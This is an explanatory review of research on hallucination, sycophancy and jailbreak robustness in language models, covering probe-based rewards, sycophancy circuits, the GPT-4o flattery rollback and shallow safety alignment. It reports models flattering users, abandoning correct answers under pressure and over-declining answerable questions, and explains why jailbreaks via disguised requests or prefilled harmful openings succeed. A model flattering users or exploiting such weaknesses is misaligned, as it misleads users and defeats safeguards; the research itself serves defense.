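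A developer can train a model to abstain by fine-tuning it to say "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong, but the model may learn to decline too often. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly. After training, it declines 30 of the questions it used to get wrong, but also 15 that it used to get right. Errors fall from 40 to 10 and correct answers from 60 to 45. If each correct answer earns one point, the model's score falls from 60 to 45 when errors carry no penalty, but rises from 20 to 35 when each error loses a point. Whether the training appears to succeed therefore depends on the scoring rule. Truthfulness training can also have side effects that neither score measures, such as weaker refusal of harmful requests.

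### Features as Rewards

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to correct its false claims, but checking millions of claims is expensive. In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, published a cheaper approach. They used probes on the model's activations to supply the rewards.

To train the probes, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extract about 5 million claims from Gemma-3-12B's answers and check them by searching the web. Each round of reinforcement learning then has five steps:

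1. The model in training writes long answers to factual prompts.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text. One probe reads the copy's activations to find where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the chance that the claim is false. The system flags a claim if that chance is at least 70%.
3. In a separate prompt, the model sees the flagged claim and chooses to keep, correct or retract it. It makes 32 attempts for each claim.
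4. A correction probe estimates the chance that a correction replaced the error with a true statement. A retraction probe estimates the chance that a retraction withdrew the right claim.
5. Training makes the attempts that scored above the average for their claim more likely.

The two kinds of attempt need separate rewards because retracting is easier than correcting. A correction earns the probe's score, up to 0.95. A retraction earns

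reward = 0.65 × (probe score − λ),

where the part in parentheses must stay between 0.1 and 0.95. The value of λ rises when retractions exceed 40% of attempts and falls when they are rarer. With λ at 0.1, a retraction that scores 0.9 earns 0.52. A correction with an 80% chance of success earns more than that, and one with a 30% chance earns less. The model therefore gains by correcting what it probably knows and retracting the rest. Gemma also screens the attempts, so that unreadable ones earn −0.2 and vague ones earn nothing.

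The researchers estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing. Using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,000.

### Where the 58% reduction came from

The trained model achieves the reported 58% reduction in hallucinations only when the probes run as it writes. When the probes flag a claim, the system pauses the answer, has the model write 32 possible responses, inserts the best one and lets the model continue.

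The original model made 17.5 false claims per answer on the test prompts. The trained model made 15.8 on its own, a reduction of 10%. Leaving corrections and retractions in the text led it to write fewer new false claims, which lowered the count to 9.6, a further reduction of 35 percentage points. Subtracting the flagged claims that the model fixed or withdrew, and adding back the true claims that it damaged, gives the equivalent of 7.4 false claims, a further reduction of 13 points.

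Prasad and colleagues also ran the monitoring system on the untrained model and on a version they fine-tuned on the probes' training examples. The table compares reductions in false claims when the model makes one attempt per flagged claim instead of 32. Some figures are calculated from the paper's detailed counts.

| Model | No monitoring | Corrections recorded separately | Corrections left in the text |
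|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | Baseline | 6% | 31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | 10% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning from probes | 10% | 31% | 57% |

More than half of the headline reduction therefore requires no training. Reinforcement learning still adds a good deal and clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, although the researchers evaluated the fine-tuned model only once. They also compared two ways of choosing among 256 attempts per claim from the untrained model. Using the probes to choose resolved about 34% of correctly flagged claims, while having Gemma grade its own attempts from 1 to 10 resolved about 22%. In an earlier version of the project, using Gemma's grades as the training reward made the model hallucinate more. The comparisons did not include a simple prompt asking the model to be cautious from the start.

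The 999 held-out prompts covered biography, medicine, law and citations, all of which were also in the training data, so the evidence for generalization to other subjects is weak. Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the results, although the researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand. They also ran ten standard benchmarks to look for lost capability. The largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, but none of the ten measures hallucination in long answers.

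The probes remained about as accurate after training. With corrections recorded separately, they caught 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. With corrections left in the text, they caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. The reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the trained model's activations or the original's. Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards* credits the frozen copy, because the model could not earn rewards by altering the activations that the probes read. However, researchers disagree about how safe it is to train against internal signals.

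### Repair, or a better response to a warning

The probes could detect most false claims before any reinforcement learning, so the model already contained a warning signal. Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not act on it. The model may not be confident that the task calls for facts, since people also ask for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the parts of the model that check facts may be too weakly connected to its output, which resembles the weak, late push toward declining to answer that Nguyen and colleagues found.

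Most of the improvement seems to come from responding better to that signal. With the monitor off, the trained model still made 90% as many false claims as before training. When the probes wrongly flagged true claims, the untrained model kept more than a third of them, but the trained model corrected or retracted almost all of them. This may be because training gave no reward for keeping a claim, even a true one. These changes damaged nearly one true claim per answer, out of about 59.

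Leaving corrections in the text also derailed the answer in about 3% of cases. In one, the model was discussing a real court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*. After correcting one detail, it wrote that it knew of no such case, then repeatedly retracted what it wrote next.

The 10% reduction without monitoring is the best evidence of a deeper change. The rewards applied only to what the model did about flagged claims, yet its original answers also became more accurate. The number of claims per answer barely changed, from 63.6 to 63.4, so the model did not improve by saying less. Training may therefore have partly repaired a small cause. A stronger test would be to turn off the monitor, alter the doubt signal in the original and trained models, and see whether the trained model responds to it more.

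### Hallucination-linked neurons

Other researchers look for individual neurons, the units inside a model's feed-forward layers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, trained a classifier to distinguish true from false trivia answers using as few neurons as possible, and found that fewer than 0.1% were enough. In Gemma-3-4B, the classifier was right 77% of the time on the original trivia dataset and 71% on biomedical questions, compared with 62% and 56% for randomly chosen neurons. For Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on questions about invented things was 43%, which is worse than chance.

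Amplifying these neurons generally made models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, give in to users who challenged a correct answer, and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply. If so, a fix for hallucination could also affect sycophancy and refusal.

Later studies make the neurons look less promising as a target. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that such neurons can be used to detect hallucinations, but 19 of the 22 they selected had close substitutes elsewhere in the network. Turning off the selected neurons in Gemma-3-4B lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while turning off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Their grader counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have declined to answer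 more often instead of knowing less, but the result offers no evidence of a repair. They did not test other capabilities.

How well the detectors generalize depends on how the new data differs from the training data. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors on six subjects, including law, finance and computer code. Within a subject, a detector ranked a wrong answer above a right one 78% of the time, but in a new subject only 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer, with their trivia detector reaching 87% on biomedical questions. One likely reason is that all of Cavus and colleagues' datasets asked for facts, while Vaddi and Vaddi also counted mistakes in tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial news, which many people wouldn't call hallucinations. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that features from a sparse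 autoencoder transfer across subjects better than raw activations do, but this result is also about detection.

### Internal signals compared with simpler methods

Nguyen and colleagues compared internal and output-level methods more directly. They trained a small classifier to read the answer-or-decline circuit and decide whether the model should answer. The table shows how often each method made the right decision, averaged over ten models and three datasets.

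| Method | Basis for the decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Whether repeated answers differ in meaning | 55% |
| MERA | Steering, with an option to abstain | 61% |
| Multi-LLM | Agreement between models | 67% |
| The model's own choice | The margin | 69% |
| Random components | A classifier on parts outside the circuit | 69% |
| HaMI | A detector that reads whole activations | 79% |
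| Circuit classifier | Parts inside the circuit | 81% |

With the classifier, the models also declined 13% of answerable questions, down from 32%, so the classifier avoided the trade-off that came with amplifying the circuit. On two datasets not used in training, it beat the models' own choices in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 6.9 percentage points, and it beat HaMI in 19 of them.

Semantic entropy may do poorly here because a model can give the same unfounded answer every time. The comparison also did not include instructing the model to admit uncertainty or fine-tuning it to abstain, the two methods a developer would probably try first. Finding the circuit helped mainly by showing where to read the doubt signal. Like any filter, the classifier does not change the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on questions with no supported answer, and the doubt signal may be absent when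 a model is confidently wrong about an answerable question.

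## Sycophancy

When a model hallucinates, it often lacks the right answer, but a sycophantic model would have given the right answer if the user hadn't expressed an opinion. A fix for sycophancy therefore has to change how much the user's opinion influences the response. OpenAI had to make such a fix quickly in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. After two days of monitoring, the company changed the system prompt late on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

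A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt from before and after the change. Fortune (2025) reported that the first version instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe," and the second instructed it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who initially blamed the prompt, writing that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects but had "found an antidote."

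OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that training had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave a fuller account. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, and their relative weights shape what the model learns. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

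An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings carry a fifth of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.58 to 0.50. If they carry half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55. The preference reverses once the ratings carry more than a third of the weight, although neither signal has changed.

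OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and neither of its posts describes retraining the model with one change removed at a time. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so its success does not show which ones caused the sycophancy. Restoring the old weights was sensible because it works whatever the cause. But it would not stop another update trained on the same ratings from causing the problem again, so OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

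OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. The standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behavioral problems even when other measurements look good.

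An earlier method tried to correct the reward itself. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2024 trained a probe to detect sycophancy in the activations of a reward model, the model that scores answers during training. They used the probe's output as a penalty on the score. When they generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the best adjusted score, the chosen answers were less sycophantic. This selection doesn't change the model that writes the answers, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from training on the adjusted reward.

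The GPT-4o episode mostly involved flattery and validation, while the research on internal causes mostly measures whether a model abandons a correct answer. A fix for one may not help with the other. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that editing models to yield less on factual questions had no consistent effect on excessive praise or on validation of users' personal judgments.

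### The circuit behind caving

Models can follow even very weak hints. Gupta and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b a hint that began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option. The model chose that option 71% of the time, compared with 14% without the hint.

Gupta and colleagues studied four kinds of hint toward a wrong option: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and an example in which the same question has the wrong label. Researchers usually treat these as separate biases. To test whether the biases share a mechanism, Gupta and colleagues patched one attention head at a time with its activation from the prompt without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many answers returned to the correct option. They then patched the highest-ranked heads together and tested the effect almost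 entirely on new failures.

| Model | Failures reversed by 8 heads | Failures reversed by 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of failures in the first three models. The effect was more spread out in Qwen-2.5-14B, so not every model has a compact circuit. But the same heads play a role across different kinds of hint. Heads chosen without using one kind of hint still reversed 60% to 98% of the failures that kind caused in the two models tested.

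The circuit seems to predate alignment training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Gupta and colleagues copied part of the pretrained model's weights for six of these heads into a supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu-3. The copy should have reduced caving if fine-tuning had built it into those weights, but the caving rate was 81% to 82% afterward, compared with 80% before. This rules out only the copied weights as the source of the difference, because the heads still received their inputs from the rest of the fine-tuned model.

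Pretrained models also cave often when given questions as plain text. On questions that both versions answered correctly without a hint, the pretrained Llama caved 75% of the time and its chat version 58%. Tuning significantly reduced caving in four of the six models compared this way. Tests in chat format can make tuning appear to increase caving, because most of the pretrained models rarely answer correctly in that format and so have few correct answers to give up.

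About 200 assistant examples without hints are enough to make caving appear in chat. After that training, the pretrained Llama chose the hinted option on 86% to 94% of a fixed set of prompts. The Tulu-3 version, which was trained on 939,000 examples, chose it on 80%. Even 200 examples of computer code raised the rate to between 81% and 91%. A developer therefore cannot prevent caving just by removing sycophantic conversations from the training data. Patching the eight heads identified in Meta's own chat model reversed 54% to 73% of the new failures after general training.

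### What the last training stage adds

The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of the 13 comparisons that Gupta and colleagues made. In those 12, a hint raised the probability of the wrong option by 1 to 12 percentage points more after this stage than before it. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights barely changed during the stage.

The researchers then looked for the part of the model responsible. They took the models from before and after this stage and ran each with the attention patterns that the other produced on the same prompt, in six middle layers only. The result is

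share moved = change caused by the swap ÷ original difference between the two models.

If a hint adds 10 points in the earlier model and 20 in the later one, and the swap lowers the later model's figure to 13, the share moved is 7 points of the 10-point difference, or 70%. For hints such as "I think the answer is B," the actual shares were 61% to 73% in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whether the earlier or later model received the other's patterns. Answers to questions without hints stayed correct.

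For Tulu, the first control experiment failed the researchers' own criterion. Some random sets of layers moved about as much of the difference as the six chosen ones, apparently because they included a layer with one of the circuit's most important heads. When the researchers excluded that layer, all 20 new random sets for each pair of models moved less than 30% of the difference. The evidence for these middle layers is therefore good, but a fix could also act elsewhere.

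Meta's chat model and Tulu-3 come from the same pretrained Llama, but a hint's effect is about 15 points smaller in Meta's model than in the final Tulu model. That gap is larger than the effect of reinforcement learning in any of the 13 comparisons, so a developer may gain more by changing the whole training recipe than by adjusting its last stage.

### Why a fix for the circuit may not reach conversation

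Gupta and colleagues also used open trivia questions, which are closer than multiple-choice questions to how most people talk to a model. In each question the user stated a mistaken belief, and the researchers checked whether the model then gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. Patching the circuit reversed only 15.6% of failures in Gemma-2-2b, while patching random heads reversed 1.3% to 7.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the circuit reversed four of 56 failures, one more than the best random set of heads.

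In the same Gemma model, patching the circuit had reversed 80% of the multiple-choice failures caused by a user's suggestion. A developer who weakened these heads could therefore remove most caving from a benchmark while leaving most of it in conversation. In ordinary use, that would count as suppression, even though the developer had correctly identified a cause of the test failures. Before building such a fix, the developer should repeat the patching experiment on free-form answers.

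The heads may be more useful for locating a hint. In Gemma-2-2b, masking the six tokens that one head attended to most restored correct free-form answers 88% of the time, about as often as masking the exact words of the user's wrong suggestion. When the prompt contained no hint, the same masking lowered accuracy to 84% on questions the model had previously answered correctly. Masking also blocks good suggestions along with bad ones, as did reducing attention to the hint in the earlier experiments.

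If models cave because they are unsure, making them more confident might help. Gupta and colleagues steered models toward higher confidence in 13 settings and found no consistent effect on caving. Asking the model to reason before answering, which requires no knowledge of the circuit, worked better, but mainly when the model could work out the answer for itself. In Tulu-3-8B, reasoning reduced caving from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

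### Three kinds of fine-tuning on the same tests

O'Brien and colleagues compared three ways to train sycophancy out of Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Synthetic-data fine-tuning uses generated examples in which the user's opinion doesn't affect the right answer. Supervised pinpoint tuning, a method from 2024, updates only the attention heads that most affect sycophancy, which numbered 48 in this comparison.

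Their own method updates about 3% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers. They choose these neurons using a probe that predicts sycophancy from sparse autoencoder features, and freeze the rest with a mask. To limit side effects, the loss also penalizes departures from the original model's token probabilities.

The table shows how often each model preferred a sycophantic answer to a neutral one on questions about natural language processing (NLP), politics and philosophy. Lower is better, and choosing at random would give about 50%.

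| Method | 2B: NLP | 2B: politics | 2B: philosophy | 9B: NLP | 9B: politics | 9B: philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 91% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Synthetic data | 49% | 49% | 80% | 99% | 75% | 99% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 90% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Selected neurons | 50% | 80% | 50% | 83% | 86% | 61% |
| Neurons chosen without the autoencoder | 50% | 86% | 54% | 80% | 92% | 70% |

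Tuning the selected neurons greatly reduced the NLP and philosophy scores in the smaller model but raised the politics score from 50% to 80%. The larger model showed the same pattern, with smaller improvements. The paper's discussion lists politics among the tests that improved, but its tables contradict this. A developer who looked only at NLP and philosophy would have called this the best method and released a model that agreed more with users about politics.

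Even the good scores are hard to interpret, because a model could score 50% either by learning to ignore the user's opinion or by losing the ability to distinguish the two answers. The researchers ran no general capability test that could help separate these explanations.

Pinpoint tuning barely changed any of the six scores, but it did better on Syco-Bench, a set of four tests that includes acceptance of delusional statements. It was the only method that reduced acceptance of these statements in both models, from 2.9 to 2.5 in the smaller one and from 3.0 to 2.3 in the larger. Tuning the selected neurons increased acceptance to 3.3 and 3.4, respectively, but made the models mirror the user's position much less. Synthetic data reduced mirroring in the smaller model and increased it in the larger one. No method was best across these tests, which is further evidence that sycophancy is several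 behaviors.

The comparison also gives little evidence about where in a model to intervene, because each method used its own training data. A fair test would train heads, neurons and whole models on the same examples, and include randomly chosen neurons as a control. Neurons chosen by a probe on ordinary activations performed about as well overall as those chosen with the autoencoder (last row of the table), so the benefit of the autoencoder is uncertain.

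### Steering attention heads

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions and then challenged their answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes to detect conversations in which the model gave up a correct answer, and used the probes' weights as steering directions.

Intervening where a probe was accurate did not always work well. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the full activation at one layer was 99.6% accurate, but with full activations steered, the model still gave up correct answers 41% of the time. Steering the outputs of selected attention heads reduced this to 34%. The researchers suggest that heads work better because they carry information from the user's challenge to the new answer.

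They built the directions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and then tried them on MMLU and on ARC, which contains school science questions. The table shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

| Model and method | TruthfulQA | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, no fix | 40.7% | 52.0% | 52.4% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 52.1% | 53.8% |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 53.8% | 52.6% |
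| Steered heads | 34.4% | 44.4% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no fix | 51.7% | 63.9% | 53.4% |
| System prompt | 37.5% | 58.3% | 49.6% |
| Random direction in heads | 42.7% | 61.9% | 51.8% |
| Steered heads | 25.0% | 58.8% | 46.7% |

Steering transferred unevenly between datasets. Gemma kept its improvement on MMLU but had almost none on ARC. Llama's sycophancy rate fell by 27 points on TruthfulQA but by only 5 to 7 on the other two sets, and on MMLU a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful worked equally well. Steering the heads in a random direction produced about a third of Llama's improvement on TruthfulQA, so some of that improvement may have had nothing to do with sycophancy.

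The steered models still seem able to change their answers when challenged. The published rates imply that Gemma corrected a wrong answer on about 18% of all TruthfulQA questions with steering, compared with 11% without it. Llama did so on 11% with steering and 12% without it. But the challenge contained no information, so these rates do not show how the models would respond to a user who explained why they were wrong.

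### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested how often frontier models adopt an answer suggested by the user. On half of the questions, the user suggested a correct answer after the model had got it wrong, and on the other half, a wrong answer after the model had got it right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time, so a test of deference to users would strongly favor Opus 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

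A desire to please the user explains little of this behavior. A user's false claim had about the same effect whether researchers told models that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. System prompts warning against deference to users also made models less responsive to trustworthy sources, although the prompts did not mention those sources.

Removing weights had the same side effect. The researchers estimated how much setting a weight to zero would change the loss:

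predicted change in loss = −weight × gradient of the loss for that weight.

If a weight has a large positive value on sycophantic answers, removing it should make those answers less likely. In each of two small models with billions of weights, the researchers looked for weights with such values, excluded those that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set 1,000 of the rest to zero. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new wording, and general performance stayed close to the original. However, the models also became less willing to correct wrong answers when a reliable source told them to. Most tests would not have detected this side effect, so the change would have looked like a precise repair.

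The researchers then searched for weights that support learning from reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 they found were the same as in the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples gave 70% to 85% overlap. The two behaviors therefore share some weights but also have many of their own, so a more selective fix may be possible.

Training on both behaviors is one way to look for it. Ma and colleagues used DPO to teach models to keep correct answers under pressure, to accept evidence against wrong answers, or to do both. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the change in yielding to unsupported pressure, which should be negative. The second is the change in correcting a wrong answer after seeing a reference note, which should be positive.

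| Training examples | TruthfulQA | PopQA | EX-FEVER | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −27 / 0 | −42 / +10 | −33 / −54 | −26 / −18 |
| Accept evidence | +21 / +8 | −26 / +12 | +4 / −13 | +12 / +15 |
| Both | −21 / +12 | −47 / +14 | −26 / +1 | +11 / +7 |

On EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, training only on examples of resisting pressure prevented more good corrections than bad changes. Adding examples of accepting good corrections avoided this problem, but it increased yielding to pressure on AQuA, a set of math problems. By the researchers' count, training only on resistance reduced yielding without making models worse at accepting good corrections in three of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, while training on both kinds of example improved both behaviors in nine. Qwen3-8B had the worst results. It yielded only 17% of the time before training, and training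 it to resist pressure made it yield more on every dataset.

Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the behaviors by steering. The directions for yielding and updating had a cosine similarity of about 0.6, so pushing a model one unit away from yielding also pushes it 0.6 units away from updating. The remedy is to subtract the shared part:

adjusted yielding direction = yielding direction − its projection onto the updating direction.

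The adjusted direction is perpendicular to the updating direction, so a push along it does not move the activation along the updating direction. In tests on TruthfulQA, ten of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from five before the adjustment. The best setting for Llama-3.1-8B reduced yielding by 9 points and increased updating by 2 to 5 points. This is a modest result for a setting picked from many on one dataset, and it suggests that the behaviors interact later in the model even when their directions do not overlap.

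A more successful approach first decides which parts of the prompt are pressure and which are evidence. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, have the model quote both kinds of text in a separate call. While the model writes its answer, their method reduces attention to the pressure and increases attention to the evidence. In ordinary attention layers, multiplying the weights on some tokens by λ changes their share of attention to

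new share = λ × old share ÷ (1 + (λ − 1) × old share).

If the user's insistence receives 20% of the attention and λ is 0.1, its share falls to 2.4%. This method treats a bare opinion differently from a document, unlike a fixed reduction for every suggestion.

In the hardest test, the user insisted on one answer while a passage supported another. The method reduced how often Qwen3.5-9B followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%, and increased how often it followed the passage from 44.0% to 58.2%. Choosing the same number of tokens at random removed most of the benefit, so the method depends on correctly identifying pressure and evidence.

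Of these methods, this one separates the two behaviors most clearly, but the benchmark makes the task easier than it is in practice. The benchmark always counts the passage as correct, even when the researchers have altered it to state something false, so the method would also strengthen the influence of a misleading document. The scored questions are also limited to ones the model answers correctly on its own, so He and colleagues did not test what happens when the model is wrong and the user corrects it without citing evidence.

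## Refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks

Developers want to weaken the influence of sycophancy, but for refusal they want to add a condition under which the model declines to use its knowledge. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to pretrained models and their chat versions. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 69% of the time, and its chat version 0%. For Gemma-7B, the rates were 85% and 2%.

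The chat models still contain the knowledge behind those answers. Much of that knowledge, such as ordinary chemistry, is also needed for harmless requests, so most developers train models to refuse instead of trying to remove it. A repaired model would refuse based on the harm in a request, however the user worded it. If training has only suppressed the behavior, the model refuses based on the usual signs of harm, and a jailbreak succeeds by avoiding those signs.

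### What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) gives an early account of the mechanism. It starts from the observation that harm usually comes from the combination of a task, called the operator, and the thing the task applies to, called the operand. "Design a bomb" is harmful, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not.

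To study such combinations in a fully controlled setting, they built an artificial language. A grammar generates strings of symbols as operands, and each operator replaces the symbols by a fixed one-to-one rule. A small model first learned the grammar, then learned to apply the operators. Finally, it learned to output a null symbol, representing a refusal, whenever the operator and operand formed an unsafe combination. The researchers ran this last stage with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO, and with unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer.

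They then examined the feed-forward layers and computed

weight change = weights after safety training − weights before it.

The change was small, and it responded strongly to unsafe inputs but hardly at all to safe ones. It also pushed activations in directions that the earlier weights barely used. Unsafe inputs therefore formed their own cluster. The researchers found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3.

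The simplest such change measures how far an activation lies along one direction and adds a proportional push toward refusal. Suppose the model refuses when the push exceeds 0.5.

| Input (invented numbers) | Push | Push with the change doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 0.90: refuses | 1.80: refuses |
| Harmful, partly disguised | 0.30: answers | 0.60: refuses |
| Harmful, well disguised | 0.05: answers | 0.10: answers |
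| Harmless | 0.05: answers | 0.10: answers |

When Jain and colleagues tried this kind of amplification, multiplying the weight change by more than one made the model trained with supervised fine-tuning more robust to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs. But as the third row shows, no multiplier can separate a disguised request from a harmless one if both produce the same push.

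Successful jailbreaks in the artificial language resembled that third row, in that their activations lay close to those of safe inputs and the weight change barely affected them. Against one DPO-trained model, success rates ranged from 31.5% to 97.2% across jailbreak types, and the stronger types produced activations closer to the safe ones. One likely reason is that safety datasets are much smaller and less varied than pretraining data, so a model can understand requests in forms that its safety training never covered.

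### Refusal in the first few words

Even when a model recognizes a harmful request, its refusal may depend on how the answer begins. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize." When they made the pretrained version, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot," its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. The pretrained model already tended to continue a refusal once the answer had opened with one.

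Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first words. The probability of a harmful answer is

chance of the full answer = chance of its opening × chance of the rest, given the opening.

Suppose that before training, a model has a 0.6 chance of beginning a harmful answer and a 0.5 chance of continuing once one has begun, so the chance of both is 0.3. If training cuts the first chance to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the chance of both falls to 0.0005. The model then passes ordinary tests, but it is still just as likely to continue a harmful answer once one has begun.

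To see whether real models had this weakness, Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that chat models and their pretrained versions assigned to each token in harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterward. When an answer already had a harmful opening, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than 50%.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin by complying. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never produces a half-finished harmful answer for the reward to penalize. Their remedy is to supply the missing cases, in which a refusal follows the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer:

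loss = 0.2 × loss on refusing after *k* harmful tokens + 0.8 × loss on ordinary answers.

Half the time *k* is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The ordinary answers come from the original model, so that training preserves the model's usual behavior.

With 256 harmful examples, this recovery training cut the attack success rate from 57% to 4.5% when the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already written. The rate fell from 66% to 19% for automatically optimized prompts and from 55% to 11% for unusual sampling settings. In a general comparison, a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Although the fix works at the output level, it changed behavior under attacks that do not resemble its training examples, which is some evidence that it reached a cause.

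Later work extends both the diagnosis and the remedy. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text about three times as much as standard DPO overall and nearly three times as much between tokens 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. A developer can detect this signal by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and applying a probe to the activation there. The signal is much weaker in the words of the answer itself. As with the doubt signals in hallucination, the model contains information that does not prevent the bad answer, but a defense can use it to stop the answer.

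### Incomplete safety learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that shallow refusal instead results from training on one token at a time. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive strong training signals, while the signal weakens for later tokens. On this account, safety training starts to change the model's preferences late in an answer but doesn't finish.

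To find the unfinished places, they look for base-favored tokens, which are tokens that the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. They counted about 45 at the start of harmful answers and 35 later on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. Most of the common ones were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. The counts are hard to interpret because whenever two models' probabilities differ, each model gives some tokens a higher probability than the other does. The comparison also paired a pretrained Llama-3.1 with a chat model from the earlier Llama-3, so some differences may be unrelated to safety.

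An intervention gives better evidence. While the aligned model wrote, the researchers lowered the score of each base-favored token:

new score = aligned score − α × (pretrained score − aligned score).

This method exaggerates the changes made by alignment training, much as Jain and colleagues did by multiplying the weight change. In tests where the model's answer had already begun harmfully, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on eight of nine general benchmarks moved by 1.2 points or less, but the score on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, fell by 4.7 points. The method also requires running both models at once.

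Bach and colleagues therefore built the penalty into training. The table shows how often the resulting models continued a harmful answer that had already begun.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

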